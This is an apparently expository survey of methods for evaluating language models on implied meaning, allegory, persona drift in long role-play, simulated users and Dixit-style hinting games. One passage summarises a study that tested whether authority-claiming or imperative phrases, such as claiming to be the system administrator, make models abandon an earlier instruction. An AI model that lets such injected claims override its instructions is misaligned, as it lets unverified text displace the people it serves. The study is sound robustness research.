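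Neither chain-of-thought nor theory-of-mind prompts helped the strongest model, Gemini 3.5 Flash. It scored 93.5% in English with the direct question, 93.3% with chain of thought and 91.8% with theory of mind, and its Chinese scores followed the same pattern. Llama-3.3-70B, a much weaker model, improved with theory of mind from 66.8% to 70.6% in English and from 54.3% to 60.8% in Chinese. Arai and Ren's extra instructions also helped small models far more than large ones. Perhaps the strongest models already consider what a speaker intends, and such prompts make up for a weakness more than they add an ability. GPT-4o's six-point gain from the Grice summary fits this pattern less well, but it is an older model and had more room to improve.

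### Allegories, authors and historians

Context can change the meaning of a whole story. In *Beneath the Surface*, Ahuja, Li and Lampinen (2026) tested this with allegories, stories whose events stand for something else. They had Gemini 2.5 Flash write ten science-fiction or fantasy stories about each of 27 historical events, without naming the event or anyone involved. In one story, scholars rule that a matriarch's extended reign is illegitimate. She responds with emergency powers, and her son forces "Soul-Binding" rituals on the population. The story stands for the Emergency in India, when Indira Gandhi's government suspended civil liberties and her son Sanjay led a campaign of forced sterilisation.

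The tested models then interpreted the stories under three prompts. One cast the model as a famous newspaper critic and asked for an in-depth analysis. Another asked only what the model thought of the story. The third cast it as a Harvard historian and asked whether the author was alluding to a historical event. Each prompt had a version with no names, one with an author's name and one that gave the model a name. The names suited the event, so a story about the Emergency might have an author with an Indian name.

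| Model | Critic, no name | Critic, author's name | Historian, no name | Historian, author's name | Historian, reader's name |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 26% | 34% | 63% | 72% | 73% |
| GPT-5 | 62% | 70% | 93% | 96% | 95% |
| GPT-5-mini | 11% | 14% | 63% | 72% | 66% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 45% | 49% | 65% | 69% | 70% |

Gemini 2.5 Pro's score rose from 26% to 73%, and 37 of those 47 points came from switching to the historian prompt, which asks outright for a historical allusion. Adding a name improved the score by only 3 to 10 points, depending on the prompt. Ahuja and colleagues nevertheless emphasise information about the author and reader when they summarise these results.

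The critic prompt measures how often a model volunteers the intended interpretation, while the historian prompt measures how often it can identify the event when asked. A model that answers as a critic and discusses tyranny and resistance without mentioning India may still have recognised the parallel, since the critic prompt doesn't include a question about history. GPT-5-mini scored 11% as a critic and 63% as a historian, which suggests that it could recognise many allusions it didn't mention.

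#### Clues in the names

An author's name can be legitimate context. A story about a matriarch and her son is more likely to be about the Emergency if an Indian novelist wrote it, and a human critic would take that into account. The reader's name provides no such evidence, because a story's meaning doesn't depend on who reads it. But in this experiment the reader's name always matched the event, so a model that interpreted every story as Indian history because its prompt gave it an Indian name would have scored better without reading more carefully.

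Mismatched names would help to separate these possibilities. An evaluator could give the same story an author with a Korean name. If the model still identified the Emergency, its answer would probably be based on the plot. If it switched to the Gwangju Uprising, another event in the set, its answer would be based mostly on the name. The evaluator could also change the reader's name, which ideally would not affect the answer.

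Ahuja and colleagues acknowledge that the stories were not especially subtle. GPT-5 chose the right event over a plausible wrong one 99% of the time. The results are therefore better evidence of how prompts change an interpretation than of how well models detect deeply hidden subtext.

### Permission to act on a hint

A model that ignores a hint may only need a prompt that lets it go beyond the user's request. The rubric that Harfi and colleagues added to Gemini 2.5 Pro's prompt did this, but it also told the model what to offer. A general instruction such as "mention anything useful that the user may have overlooked" would let the model go beyond the request without giving it the answer.

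A system prompt can also discourage a model from acting on what it has understood. Suppose the system prompt describes the user as a young child, but the user asks whether to switch pension providers, which implies that they are an adult. If the model still answers in very short, simple sentences, it may have missed the implication, or it may have recognized it and followed the system prompt anyway. Models sometimes keep to a child-friendly style even after identifying the user as an adult in their written reasoning. A score based only on the replies would count these cases as failures to understand.

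A system prompt that describes the user as a child applies to every reply, even as the user's messages increasingly suggest an adult. If the model keeps answering as it would to a child, it may have missed the implied information, or it may be following the prompt despite it. An evaluator can separate these explanations by rerunning the conversation with a system prompt that doesn't describe the user. If the model now answers as it would to an adult, it can use the implied information, and the original prompt was preventing it from doing so. Telling the model to adapt whenever the user seems different from the description would test whether permission is enough. The user must never say "I'm an adult" or ask for a more advanced answer, because the model would then be responding to an explicit statement or request.

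#### A control with meaningless text

Any extra text can affect a model's behaviour, even if it means nothing. Geng, Abend and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Pragmatic Influence in LLM Instructions*, measured this by giving five open-weight models pairs of conflicting instructions. For example, one instruction was to argue only that remote work improves productivity, and the other was to argue only that remote work reduces it. They preceded the second instruction with one of 400 short phrases, such as a claim to be the system administrator or a plea for help in a crisis. In the control condition, they used meaningless placeholder text of similar length.

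| Text before the second instruction | Followed the second | Followed the first | Tried to follow both |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.8% | 9.0% | 87.2% |
| Meaningless text | 26.3% | 30.3% | 42.3% |
| Meaningful phrase | 46.9% | 23.2% | 28.6% |

About half of the rise from 3.8% to 46.9% also occurred with the control, which was meaningless text. On average, this text made the models more likely to choose one instruction instead of attempting both, but it didn't make them prefer the second. With meaningful phrases, they chose the second instruction twice as often as the first. The meaning of the phrases therefore mattered, but less than a comparison with no text would suggest.

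Some of the phrases are also direct orders. "Make this the sole focus right now" tells a model to ignore the other instruction, so the model can obey it without being sensitive to social cues.

The effect varied widely between phrases. The models followed the second instruction 74% to 85% of the time with the ten most effective phrases, compared with less than 11% with the ten least effective. A reminder that the user had been patient and understanding was among the most effective, while an appeal not to let the user down was among the least. An evaluator who tried only one of these could have concluded either that emotional appeals work well or that they rarely work. Rewording can also change scores on tests of honesty and sycophancy, but the direction seems to vary between models and tests.

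### When a prompt gives away the answer

We can judge how much a prompt gives away by how much it would help someone guess the answer from the options without seeing the story. "Answer yes or no" wouldn't help. Advice to look beyond the literal meaning would let them rule out the literal option, raising their chance of guessing correctly among four options from 25% to 33%. That is a small gain, but the same advice could help a model much more if it has already used the story to narrow the options to the literal and the intended meaning.

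The historian prompt reveals that a story may contain an allusion, but it doesn't identify the event. GPT-5-mini could hardly have named the right event in 63% of the stories by guessing. The prompt is therefore suitable for testing whether a model can recognise an allusion, but not for testing whether it notices one unprompted.

For prompts that suggest a way of reading, the mix of items can decide whether the advice appears to help. Suppose a model gets 70% of items with an implied meaning right and 95% of items with a literal meaning. After the evaluator tells it to look for hidden meanings, it gets 85% of the first group and 60% of the second. If *p* is the proportion of items with an implied meaning, its overall accuracy is:

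- without the advice: 70*p* + 95(1 − *p*)
- with the advice: 85*p* + 60(1 − *p*)

On a test where every item has an implied meaning, the advice raises the score from 70% to 85%. If half the items are literal, it lowers the score from 82.5% to 72.5%. The score is the same with or without the advice when 70% of the items have an implied meaning. The advice makes the model less likely to choose a literal reading whatever the mix of items, but the resulting errors show up only on a test that includes literal items.

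It is largely unknown whether steering prompts also make models read implied meaning into literal remarks, because a literal answer is wrong on the items Sato and colleagues used and on the PILAPS tasks for which Cao and colleagues sorted the errors. Running the same prompts on a test that includes literal remarks, like Brglez and Vintar's, would be a straightforward way to find out.

### A procedure for comparing prompts

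An evaluator who wants to know what a steering prompt does could proceed as follows:

1. Settle the answer format first, and use the same format instruction in every condition. Report the share of usable answers separately from accuracy, so that a score of 1% caused by unusable replies is easy to recognise.
2. Run the test with no steering prompt beyond the format instruction, and report this default score next to every steered score. The default is closer to what ordinary users will get, since few of them will explain Grice to a chatbot. The steered score shows what a developer might achieve with a better system prompt.
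3. Write several versions of the steering prompt before seeing any results, and report the score for each. If only the best version appears, readers can't tell a reliable effect from a lucky phrase. Test the final choice on new items if the wording was based on earlier mistakes.
4. Add irrelevant prompts of about the same length. Use some meaningless text and some sensible but unrelated advice, such as an instruction to think in terms of graph theory. When testing a long theoretical prompt, also try a single sentence saying that speakers may not mean their words literally.
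5. Include items whose correct reading is literal, preferably by reusing the same words: Leo's reply is a plain answer if Maya asks what he is doing tomorrow. Report accuracy on the two kinds of item separately.
6. If the prompt supplies context, repeat some items with context that points to a different answer or should make no difference. Decide in advance whether the correct answer should change.
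7. For a test of whether the model acts on hints, compare the default with general permission to take initiative and with a prompt that states the unspoken need. If general permission is enough, the model can find the need itself. If it succeeds only when the prompt states the need, the test shows that it can provide the help but not that it can take the hint.

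## Testing role-play over many turns

A persona in a system prompt has to last for a whole conversation. A model playing Lestat de Lioncourt, the vampire from Anne Rice's novels, may start in character but sound like any other chatbot twenty messages later. Evaluators need long conversations to catch this, and a person or a program has to play the user in them.

### What evaluators score

Most role-play tests measure some version of the same five qualities. A single reply gives some evidence of each, but some aspects of every quality appear only over many turns.

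| Quality | What one reply can show | What takes a longer conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge of the character | Lestat places his childhood in eighteenth-century France | Details he invents later fit what he has already said |
| Voice | He sounds flamboyant and a little vain | He still does after a run of ordinary requests |
| Consistency | He doesn't mention being a language model | His motives and feelings change only for a reason |
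| Response to the user's lead | He notices that the user is nervous | He remembers a preference from ten messages ago |
| Development of the story | He adds something the user can respond to | The story progresses, at a pace that suits the user |

A model can be good at some parts of role-play and poor at others. *RoleRMBench & RoleRM* (Ding, Feng and colleagues, 2025) separates managing a story from staying faithful to a character's profile. Scores from PALATE, the benchmark introduced in *Beyond Borrowed Histories* (Zhu, Du and colleagues, 2026), support the distinction. Grok 4.3 and DeepSeek V4 Pro kept their characters about equally stable (4.38 and 4.41 out of 5), but Grok scored only 1.71 for moving the plot forward, while DeepSeek scored 3.81.

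### How long a character lasts

In *Persistent Personas?*, Luz de Araujo, Hedderich and colleagues (2025) tested seven models in conversations of just over 100 rounds, each round being one user message and one reply. The models were two sizes each of Gemma 3, Qwen 3 and Llama-Nemotron (4 to 49 billion parameters), and Gemini 2.5 Flash. Each model played eight fictional characters, including Lestat, HAL 9000 and Michael Scott from *The Office*, and also conversed without a persona as a baseline.

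Half the conversations were interviews, with questions such as "What is your favorite book or author?" The other half used requests that real people had sent to chatbots, such as "Could I have a recipe for shortbread?" The researchers fixed the user's messages in advance, and each model wrote its own replies. Each model produced 36 conversations, one for each combination of nine roles (counting the baseline), two kinds of conversation and two orders of questions.

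They then cut each conversation at ten evenly spaced points, from no history at all to the full 102 rounds, and added a test question after each cut. This let them reuse one long conversation for hundreds of questions. They measured:

- how well the replies within the conversations matched the character's knowledge and style and avoided breaking character, each on a five-point scale
- the character's personality, using 44 interview questions and comparing the result with a known profile
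- answers to questions about the character's life and expertise
- how well the model followed instructions, using 310 general ones and 294 with constraints that a program can check, such as using at least four different coordinating conjunctions
- refusals, using 450 safe and unsafe requests

An LLM judge scored everything except the program-checked instructions.

#### Faster loss in task-focused conversations

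Models kept to their characters less well as both kinds of conversation went on, but the decline came sooner when the user was asking for help with tasks. In those conversations, ratings of the replies were significantly below their starting level by round 7 and never recovered. In interviews, ratings were significantly lower only in the final rounds. Even the longest conversations fitted within the models' context windows, the amount of text they can process at once, so exceeding that limit doesn't explain the decline. The early decline matters most in practice, because the full conversations are longer than 99.99% of those in WildChat, a large collection of real chatbot conversations.

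Interviews and tasks are hard to compare fairly because a question like "What is the Wisconsin state bird?" gives a model less opportunity to portray Lestat than a question about his childhood. This can't easily explain the decline over time, because the researchers shuffled the questions, but it could explain some of the difference between the two kinds of conversation. Most of that difference disappeared when the same test questions followed both. Answers about the character's life got worse after both interviews and tasks, with no significant difference between them. Personality moved closer to the baseline after tasks, but its distance from the character's true profile was mostly similar. The study is therefore strong evidence that role-play gets worse over a conversation, but weaker evidence that tasks do more lasting damage than interviews.

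#### Drift towards the default

When a character faded, the models mostly returned to their ordinary behaviour rather than becoming incoherent or turning into someone else. Luz de Araujo and colleagues used software to find combinations of words that distinguished replies with a persona from replies without one. For Gaston, the vain hunter from *Beauty and the Beast*, "Magnificent" was typical of replies with the persona and "As an AI" of replies without it. As conversations went on, patterns typical of the persona became rarer and those typical of ordinary replies became more common. After the full conversations, the software found 41% fewer distinguishing patterns than at the start (95% interval 36.5% to 45.7%).

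This kind of failure is easy to overlook because the replies can still be good. The researchers give the example of a tutor who is supposed to teach by asking questions. If the tutor starts explaining the answers instead, every explanation may be correct, but the student no longer gets the intended lesson.

The researchers suggest that the growing conversation dilutes the description of the persona. *Prompting Against Persona Drift* (2026) describes a similar hypothesis, that the system prompt loses influence as the conversation grows, and cites earlier work that found drift within eight rounds. An interview may slow the process because the model's own replies give it more examples of how the character talks.

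Models without an assigned character can also drift away from their default. *The Assistant Axis* (2026) tracked the internal activity of three models and found that they drifted most often in conversations about therapy and philosophy but stayed stable in those about coding. *ContextEcho* (2026) reported drift among 23 newer models given long coding sessions, but found that one reminder largely restored the intended manner. The results for coding may differ because the papers used different measures and conversation lengths. The models in *ContextEcho* were also continuing sessions they hadn't written, so the results don't show how far they would drift in their own.

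#### The trade-off with following instructions

Models followed instructions less well with a persona than without one. In interviews, the gap on general instructions closed over time, but only because the models were gradually losing their personas. A developer who looked only at the instruction scores might think the role-play was improving.

The evidence that this gap closes is weaker than it looks. On general instructions, the judge agreed with one of the researchers barely more often than chance would predict (a kappa of 0.12), partly because both answers were often acceptable. Results on the program-checked instructions are more reliable. On those, models with a persona were less accurate in most rounds, but their accuracy in interviews fluctuated without a clear trend.

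Some unhelpful replies are good role-play. When asked for Minnie Mouse's home address, Gemini 2.5 Flash, playing the sarcastic teenager Juno MacGuff, replied that she wasn't "some Disney character's personal assistant." The baseline explained that Minnie lives in a cartoon world, which is more helpful but out of character.

Larger models lost less of their character and had a smaller trade-off, but both effects were still significant even for Gemini 2.5 Flash. All seven models are now well behind the best available, so newer ones may stay in character for longer.

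### Who plays the user?

Evaluators usually write the user's messages in advance or have a language model produce them. Using real people to play the user is expensive, and no one can repeat the same conversation with 16 models and approach each one as if it were the first.

#### A script: RMTBench

*RMTBench* (Xiang, Tang and colleagues, 2025) scripts the user's messages in advance. The tested model writes every reply itself, so the conversation history is not fixed. The benchmark has 80 characters, including celebrities, fictional figures and invented characters, some defined by only a trait or two. Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote more than 8,000 user messages in English and Chinese, and human inspectors replaced the poor ones. Each long conversation joins four shorter ones with different purposes. The user might be curious about the character, want advice, or try to break the illusion by asking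 "Which company developed you?"

RMTBench tested ten models. ChatGPT-4o's average score rose from about 78 out of 100 in the first five of 28 rounds to 82 in the last five, while Qwen2.5-7B, a small model, fell from 71 to 63. The stronger models' steady scores are compatible with *Persistent Personas* because RMTBench's average also includes qualities such as emotional expression, safety and plot, so a model could lose some of its character and make up for it with higher scores on those qualities.

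One part of RMTBench resembles the tests of planted hints. In one example, a user is considering Finland, Australia or Egypt for a trip in August, dislikes heat and once had a bad time in Melbourne. When the user asks for a recommendation, the character should choose Finland. The researchers checked that Qwen2.5-72B could identify such preferences from the user's messages and the question alone. In the full role-play conversations, the same model scored only 35% in English and 34% in Chinese. The best scores were 46% and 49%, both from Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Models are apparently much worse at using a preference while playing a character in a long conversation. But some failures may come from the role, since a character who answers with a riddle gets no credit even if the model has worked out the answer.

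As in any replay, the user can't react. If Socrates answers a question with another question, as he should, the script goes on to the next line without answering him.

#### A prompted model

A user simulator can converse with a model playing a character such as Socrates, but it often behaves unlike a real user. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) compared 31 simulators with 451 people who brought the same kinds of tasks to an AI agent. The simulators were too cooperative, too similar in style and rarely expressed frustration, and agents succeeded more often with them than with people.

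Simulated users can also lose their own persona. Abdulhai, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Consistently Simulating Human Personas with Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning*, mention simulated patients with depression who become cheerful after a single exchange. The researchers check each of the simulator's lines against its persona description and against all its earlier lines, where a single contradiction counts as a failure. They also check whether the conversation so far gives the right answers to set questions about the persona. Using such scores as a training reward reduced inconsistency by more than 55%. However, a simulator could get a perfect consistency score if the simulated user never changed their mind, as real people do.

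Role-play also depends on how users react to disagreement, since many characters are supposed to argue. *Do Simulated Users Push Back Like Real Users?* (Huang, 2026) looked at real chatbot conversations in which the assistant had challenged or endorsed something the user said. Users who replied pushed back 20.5% of the time after a challenge and 8.2% after an endorsement. One simulator built on a GPT model pushed back 27.1% of the time in both cases, while another GPT-based simulator and two based on Claude came close to the real users. Evaluators therefore have to check the particular simulator they use.

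#### A model trained on one person's chats

Zhu and colleagues tried to imitate particular people. Five volunteers wrote 5,133 messages to characters played by DeepSeek V4 Flash and rated its replies. For each volunteer, the researchers then fine-tuned a Qwen model to predict what that person would write next, or whether they would leave. They used LoRA, which trains a small set of additional weights and leaves the original model unchanged.

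The simulators were tested on real conversations kept out of training. A judge saw the conversation so far and two possible next messages, one from the person and one from the simulator, and had to pick the person's. The *fooling rate* is how often the judge picked the simulator's message, so a rate of 0.5 means the judge can't tell them apart. In a separate test, a judge rated how closely each simulator's messages matched the person's way of writing and behaving.

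| Simulator | Fooling rate | Match with the person (0–100) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen without extra training | 0.002 | 15.0 |
| Prompted DeepSeek V4 Flash | 0.180 | 55.9 |
| The same, with a profile of the person | 0.242 | 61.7 |
| Qwen trained on the person's chats | 0.561 | 77.6 |

Training clearly helped, but a higher fooling rate isn't always better. The ideal is 0.5, where the judge can't tell the simulator from the human. The rate for one volunteer was 0.68, which is as far from the ideal as 0.32. The judge could partly tell the two apart, but more often took the simulator for the human.

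These tests also look at only one message at a time after a real history, so a simulator could pass and still drift after twenty messages of its own. *UXBench Pro* (2026) uses a harder check, in which a simulator takes over from the user partway through 150 real sessions and continues for several turns. It compares the continuation with what the real user did, and scores feedback, content and style separately because a simulator can sound like someone without acting like them. *Synthetic Users, Real Differences* recommends also comparing simulated and real users as groups. Each simulated conversation may look plausible alone even if the set is far too uniform.

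### PALATE: three scores for 16 models

Zhu and colleagues had each of the five simulators talk to 16 models playing ten characters, twice each, for a total of 5 × 16 × 10 × 2 = 1,600 live conversations. The characters included Bruce Wayne and several invented for the benchmark. Every conversation began with the character's prepared opening. After that nobody directed the plot, and the simulator could leave when it liked. GPT-5.5 then judged the results in three ways:

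- *Personal experience.* Each user has a separate rubric, which a language model derived from that person's rated conversations. One user likes slow warmth and awkward restraint, for example, while another likes playful repartee. The judge reads a reply and the simulated user's reaction, and estimates the probability of each rating from 1 to 5. If *p*₁ to *p*₅ are those probabilities, the score is the expected rating, 1*p*₁ + 2*p*₂ + 3*p*₃ + 4*p*₄ + 5*p*₅.
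- *Single replies.* A rubric shared by all users covers 12 qualities, including voice, knowledge and response to the user's intent.
- *Whole conversations.* Another shared rubric covers 11 qualities, including memory, pacing and the development of the relationship.

For single replies and whole conversations, the judge also gives a separate overall score, which appears below. All scores are out of 5.

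| Model | Personal, average of five users | Personal, user 1 | Personal, user 4 | Single replies | Whole conversations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 3.85 | 4.18 | 3.43 | 4.73 | 4.18 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 3.83 | 4.04 | 3.53 | 4.57 | 4.32 |
| GPT-5.1 | 3.79 | 4.18 | 3.24 | 4.67 | 4.10 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 3.91 | 4.35 | 3.46 | 4.50 | 4.02 |
| GLM-5.1 | 3.81 | 4.17 | 3.36 | 4.53 | 3.97 |
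| Claude Opus 4.8 | 3.85 | 4.23 | 3.28 | 4.53 | 3.85 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 3.77 | 4.23 | 3.17 | 4.28 | 3.79 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 3.66 | 4.00 | 3.19 | 4.20 | 3.90 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 3.61 | 4.06 | 3.00 | 4.34 | 3.71 |
| Qwen3-Max | 3.75 | 4.37 | 2.83 | 4.28 | 3.42 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 3.70 | 4.07 | 3.07 | 4.10 | 3.57 |
| Seed 2 Mini | 3.64 | 3.85 | 3.11 | 3.92 | 3.00 |
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 3.60 | 3.95 | 2.96 | 3.76 | 2.84 |
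| MiniMax M2-her | 3.25 | 3.31 | 2.75 | 3.30 | 2.80 |
| Grok 4.3 | 3.18 | 3.29 | 2.58 | 3.39 | 2.67 |
| CoSER-Llama-3.1-70B | 3.11 | 3.30 | 2.46 | 2.86 | 2.23 |

GPT-5.4 wrote the best single replies, but Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the best whole conversations. Two models specialised for role-play, MiniMax M2-her and CoSER, finished near the bottom.

The researchers emphasise that no model was best for every user. Qwen3-Max, for example, came first for user 1 and thirteenth for user 4. But the differences at the top are small, and DeepSeek V4 Pro came first or second for four of the five users, so it would be a reasonable choice for someone who wanted one model for everybody. A related model, DeepSeek V4 Flash, had played the characters in the volunteers' chats, which might have favoured DeepSeek's style, although V4 Flash itself came only seventh on personal experience.

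#### How far to trust the scores

The researchers compared the judge's scores with the volunteers' ratings, using pairs of replies from the same conversation that a volunteer had rated differently. With the personal rubric and the volunteer's real next message, the judge ranked 61% of pairs in the same order as the volunteer. With the shared rubric for single replies, it did so for 48% of pairs, while guessing would get 50%.

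The personal rubrics did better than the shared one, but they were not reliable for everyone. They were right 71% and 74% of the time for two of the volunteers, but only 53% to 54% of the time for the other three. The shared rubric had almost no connection with which replies these people enjoyed. It might still separate good models from bad ones, but this check could not test that because every reply came from the same model.

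Changing the judge affected the rankings more than repeating the conversations, which left them almost the same. On whole conversations, GPT-5.5's ranking correlated at 0.70 with Claude Opus 4.8's and 0.53 with DeepSeek V4 Pro's, compared with more than 0.9 for personal experience.

The most important limit is the sample of only five users. It can show that tastes differ, but not how common each taste is or which model most people would prefer. The users never talked to all 16 models, so nobody knows whether they would rank the models as their simulators did. All the training chats were with a single model, so a simulator has little basis for predicting how its user would react to a character who behaves very differently. The ten characters may also appear in those chats, so the test provides little evidence about unfamiliar ones.

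### Fixed history or live conversation?

Giving every model the same fixed history seems fairer, but in role-play it also means that each model has to continue a character whose earlier lines it didn't write. Zhu and colleagues tested how much this matters. They took five real conversations of more than 20 rounds and rewrote the character's lines in a better and a worse version, keeping the user's messages and the plot unchanged. Four models then wrote the next reply at 20 points in each version.

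The replies averaged 4.64 out of 5 after the better history and 4.30 after the worse one. The researchers report these as a rise of about 0.21 and a fall of about 0.13 relative to the original history. But the four models never continued the original history. Its score of 4.43 comes from the replies already in those conversations, so both differences also reflect who wrote the replies. GPT-5.1, for example, scored 0.26 above the original even after the worse history. The difference of 0.33 between the two rewritten histories better isolates the effect of the inherited history.

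The effect ranged from 0.10 for GPT-5.1 to 0.57 for DeepSeek V4 Pro. Because its size differed between models, it can change their ranking.

The history also affected the judge's scores. When the researchers swapped the histories shown to the judge, replies written after the worse history scored 4.30 beside that history but only 3.85 beside the better one, presumably because they looked poor by comparison. After separating this effect from the history's effect on the replies, the researchers estimate that the better history improved the replies by 0.49. The judge's stricter scoring beside the better history hid some of that improvement.

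RMTBench provides similar evidence. When Xiang and colleagues replaced five models' own earlier replies with ChatGPT-4o's, scores rose by about four points out of 100. Averaged over English and Chinese, Claude 3.5 Sonnet gained only about one point, while Qwen2.5-7B gained nearly seven. The gap between the best and worst of the five shrank from 12 points to 7 in English and from 16 to 9 in Chinese. ChatGPT-4o's replies acted as examples of how to play the part, which helped the weaker models most. A fixed history can therefore hide the loss of character that a long test is supposed to find.

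Outside role-play, a model's own earlier replies often matter less. In *What If LLMs Ate Their Words*, Li, Fu and colleagues (2026) reran 2,973 sharded conversations with all the model's earlier replies replaced by "Acknowledged." Final scores rose by only 0.027 on a scale from 0 to 1. But among 237 conversations chosen because the model had done badly, replacing one earlier reply improved the result in 64%. The 64% is based on the best of about six attempts per conversation, so some of the improvements may be luck. In *Evaluating Communicative Success in Machine-Translated Conversation*, only four of 12 comparisons between scripted and live conversations showed a significant difference, all with higher scores in the live ones. However, an interpreter has less influence over a conversation than a character does.

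Live conversation has its own drawbacks. One model may meet a bored user and another an enthusiastic one, partly because of what each model said earlier and partly by chance. A simulated user may also never create the situation that the evaluator wants to test. A fixed history is better for testing whether a model notices a particular hint, because it guarantees that the hint appears. ProactBench uses one for this purpose. Testing how long a model stays in character requires the model to write its own replies, but a scripted user may be enough. Testing pacing, story development or the user's enjoyment requires a live conversation, because these depend on both sides reacting to each other.

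An evaluator can also combine the two to find out why one model does better. Let *q*(*m*, *h*) be model *m*'s average score when it replies at set points in conversations that model *h* originally had with the user. The difference between models A and B in their own live conversations is then:

*q*(A, A) − *q*(B, B) = [*q*(A, A) − *q*(B, A)] + [*q*(B, A) − *q*(B, B)]

Suppose A scores 4.5 in its own conversations and B scores 4.0 in its own, but B scores 4.3 when it takes over A's conversations. Then, of A's 0.5-point lead, 0.2 comes from writing better replies at the same point in a conversation, and 0.3 comes from having built a conversation that is easier to continue well.

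## Testing whether models can hint to some listeners and not others

Role-play scores vary with the judge, partly because people disagree about what makes a good reply. Hints meant for only some listeners are easier to score, because an evaluator can ask each listener what the speaker meant. In Grice's example of two adults talking in front of a child, one adult's hint works if the other adult understands it and the child doesn't, whatever the wording.

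Games are a convenient way to run these tests. Balepur, Nguyen and Ki argue in *Can They Dixit?* (2025) that a game's fixed rules replace judges, who may favour longer answers. Ahuja and colleagues, who also ran the allegory experiment, built two games and a story-writing task on this principle.

The scoring rule compares two groups. *A* is the intended audience, which must include at least one of the other players but not all of them. *S* is the set of players who correctly work out what the sender meant. The sender succeeds only if *S* = *A*.

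Suppose Maya wants to hint to Leo about a surprise party while two other friends are listening. Leo has a 90% chance of understanding her hint, and each of the others has a 30% chance. If they interpret it independently, the probability that only Leo understands is 0.9 × 0.7 × 0.7 ≈ 0.44. With a clearer hint, Leo is certain to understand, but each of the others has a 60% chance of understanding too. The probability that only Leo understands is then 1 × 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16.

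### One round of Visual Allusions

Visual Allusions follows the rules of the board game Dixit. Each player holds six cards with dreamlike pictures. The storyteller secretly picks one and gives a clue, and every other player adds a card from their own hand that seems to fit the clue. The players then see all the cards in random order and vote for the one they think is the storyteller's.

In one round, GPT-5 chose a card showing a many-headed dragon and gave the clue "Too many heads of department." If we call the other three players Ana, Ben and Cleo, the scoring works like this:

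| Who finds the dragon | Storyteller | Other players |
|---|---|---|
| All three | 0 | 2 each |
| Ana and Ben, while Cleo votes for Ana's card | 3 | Ana 4, Ben 3, Cleo 0 |
| Nobody | 0 | 2 each, plus 1 for every vote their own card receives |

All three found it, so GPT-5 scored nothing.

The storyteller doesn't have to name an audience in advance, and any split among the listeners counts, so a clue can easily succeed by luck. Each voter chooses among three cards, because players can't vote for their own. If all three voted at random, they would all be right 1/27 of the time and all wrong 8/27 of the time, so even a meaningless clue would succeed in the other 18/27 of rounds, or 67%. Balepur and colleagues point out that the other players' cards make this less likely, because a random clue will often fit one of them better and draw votes away from the storyteller's card. Even so, Kommers,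 Mihai and colleagues (2026), in *Calibrated Ambiguity in Multimodal Language Models*, gave up scoring clues by votes after their pilot studies, because too many hopelessly vague clues succeeded by chance.

### The tournament

Ahuja and colleagues ran 100 four-player games among seven models. A player was storyteller 3.72 times per game on average and could earn three points each time, so the highest possible average storytelling score was about 11 points per game.

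| Model | Storytelling score | Everyone guessed | Nobody guessed | Some guessed | Games won |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-27B | 4.26 | 52% | 8% | 40% | 26% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 4.09 | 59% | 3% | 38% | 41% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 2.74 | 72% | 2% | 26% | 40% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 2.74 | 72% | 4% | 24% | 18% |
| GPT-5 | 2.63 | 75% | 1% | 24% | 23% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 2.47 | 74% | 3% | 23% | 23% |
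| GPT-5-mini | 2.42 | 76% | 2% | 23% | 23% |

Nearly all the failures came from clues that every other player could solve, rather than clues that were too obscure. For a rough comparison, Kommers and colleagues looked at 200 four-player rounds that people had played online, in which 60% of the clues were solved by some listeners but not all. But the cards and listeners were different, so the gap doesn't precisely measure how far models trail people.

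Gemma, a fairly small open model, was the best storyteller of the seven and the only one that didn't use a reasoning mode. General ability seems to matter little for storytelling, as GPT-5 did hardly better than GPT-5-mini. Balepur and colleagues found that five models ranked in the same order by total Dixit score as on two general leaderboards. But the totals include points for guessing other players' cards, and a model can win that way. Gemini 2.5 Flash won 40% of its games although everyone guessed 72% of its clues.

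#### Obvious clues aren't always literal

Obvious clues aren't always literal, though Ahuja and colleagues often describe them that way. "Too many heads of department" is a pun, and it was obvious because only one card had a creature with several heads. The votes show only whether listeners found the card, so they can't be used to tell whether a clue was literal.

Kommers and colleagues measured these qualities separately. They gave six open-weight models the cards from 350 rounds of Dixit played by people, and had two Gemini models rate the clues after checking their ratings against those of five human raters. When the models were given only the rules, between 28% (Gemma again) and 93% (GLM-4.6V-Flash) of their clues were too specific, compared with 2% of the human clues. A longer prompt instructed them to consider how the other players would see the clue and to prefer figurative language.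 With this prompt, GLM's clues became more figurative than people's, but 12% were still too specific. Gemma's clues were about right in 98% of rounds, compared with 97% for people.

The models seldom referred to anything outside the picture, and the longer prompt didn't change that. About 43% of the human clues relied on cultural knowledge, compared with 4% of the models'. For a card showing a woman in a snowy scene, one person's clue was "Let it go", from the film *Frozen*, and three of four players found the card. GLM's clue was "A woman in a long blue cloak." Some of this difference may come from the set-up, because people chose which card to play, often with a clue already in mind, while the models were given a card. Still, references are useful for hinting because only some listeners will recognize them.

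### Shared stories

*Common ground* is knowledge that two people share and know they share. To create it, Ahuja and colleagues put the same ten short stories in the system prompts of two copies of a model and told each copy which player was its partner. The other two players were Gemini 2.5 Flash models without the stories.

For Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, the share of obvious clues fell by 30% to 50%. In one successful round, Gemini 2.5 Pro picked a card showing a turkey and gave a clue about an awkward family meeting, which referred to a Thanksgiving dinner in one of the stories. Still, these models reached only about half of the attainable storytelling score. They often mentioned a story but also described the card well enough for outsiders to find it.

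Any split earns points, so a storyteller could score even if an outsider understood the clue and the partner didn't. Ahuja and colleagues therefore also calculated a *spark coefficient*. They took the share of one player's clues that the partner guessed and subtracted the average share that the outsiders guessed. They then did the same for the partner's clues and averaged the two differences. If Leo guesses 90% of Maya's clues and outsiders guess 70%, the difference is 0.2. If the difference for Leo's clues is 0.1, the coefficient is 0.15. A value of 1 would mean that the partners guessed all of each other's clues and the outsiders guessed none. Some of the stronger models scored significantly above zero, but the values were low.

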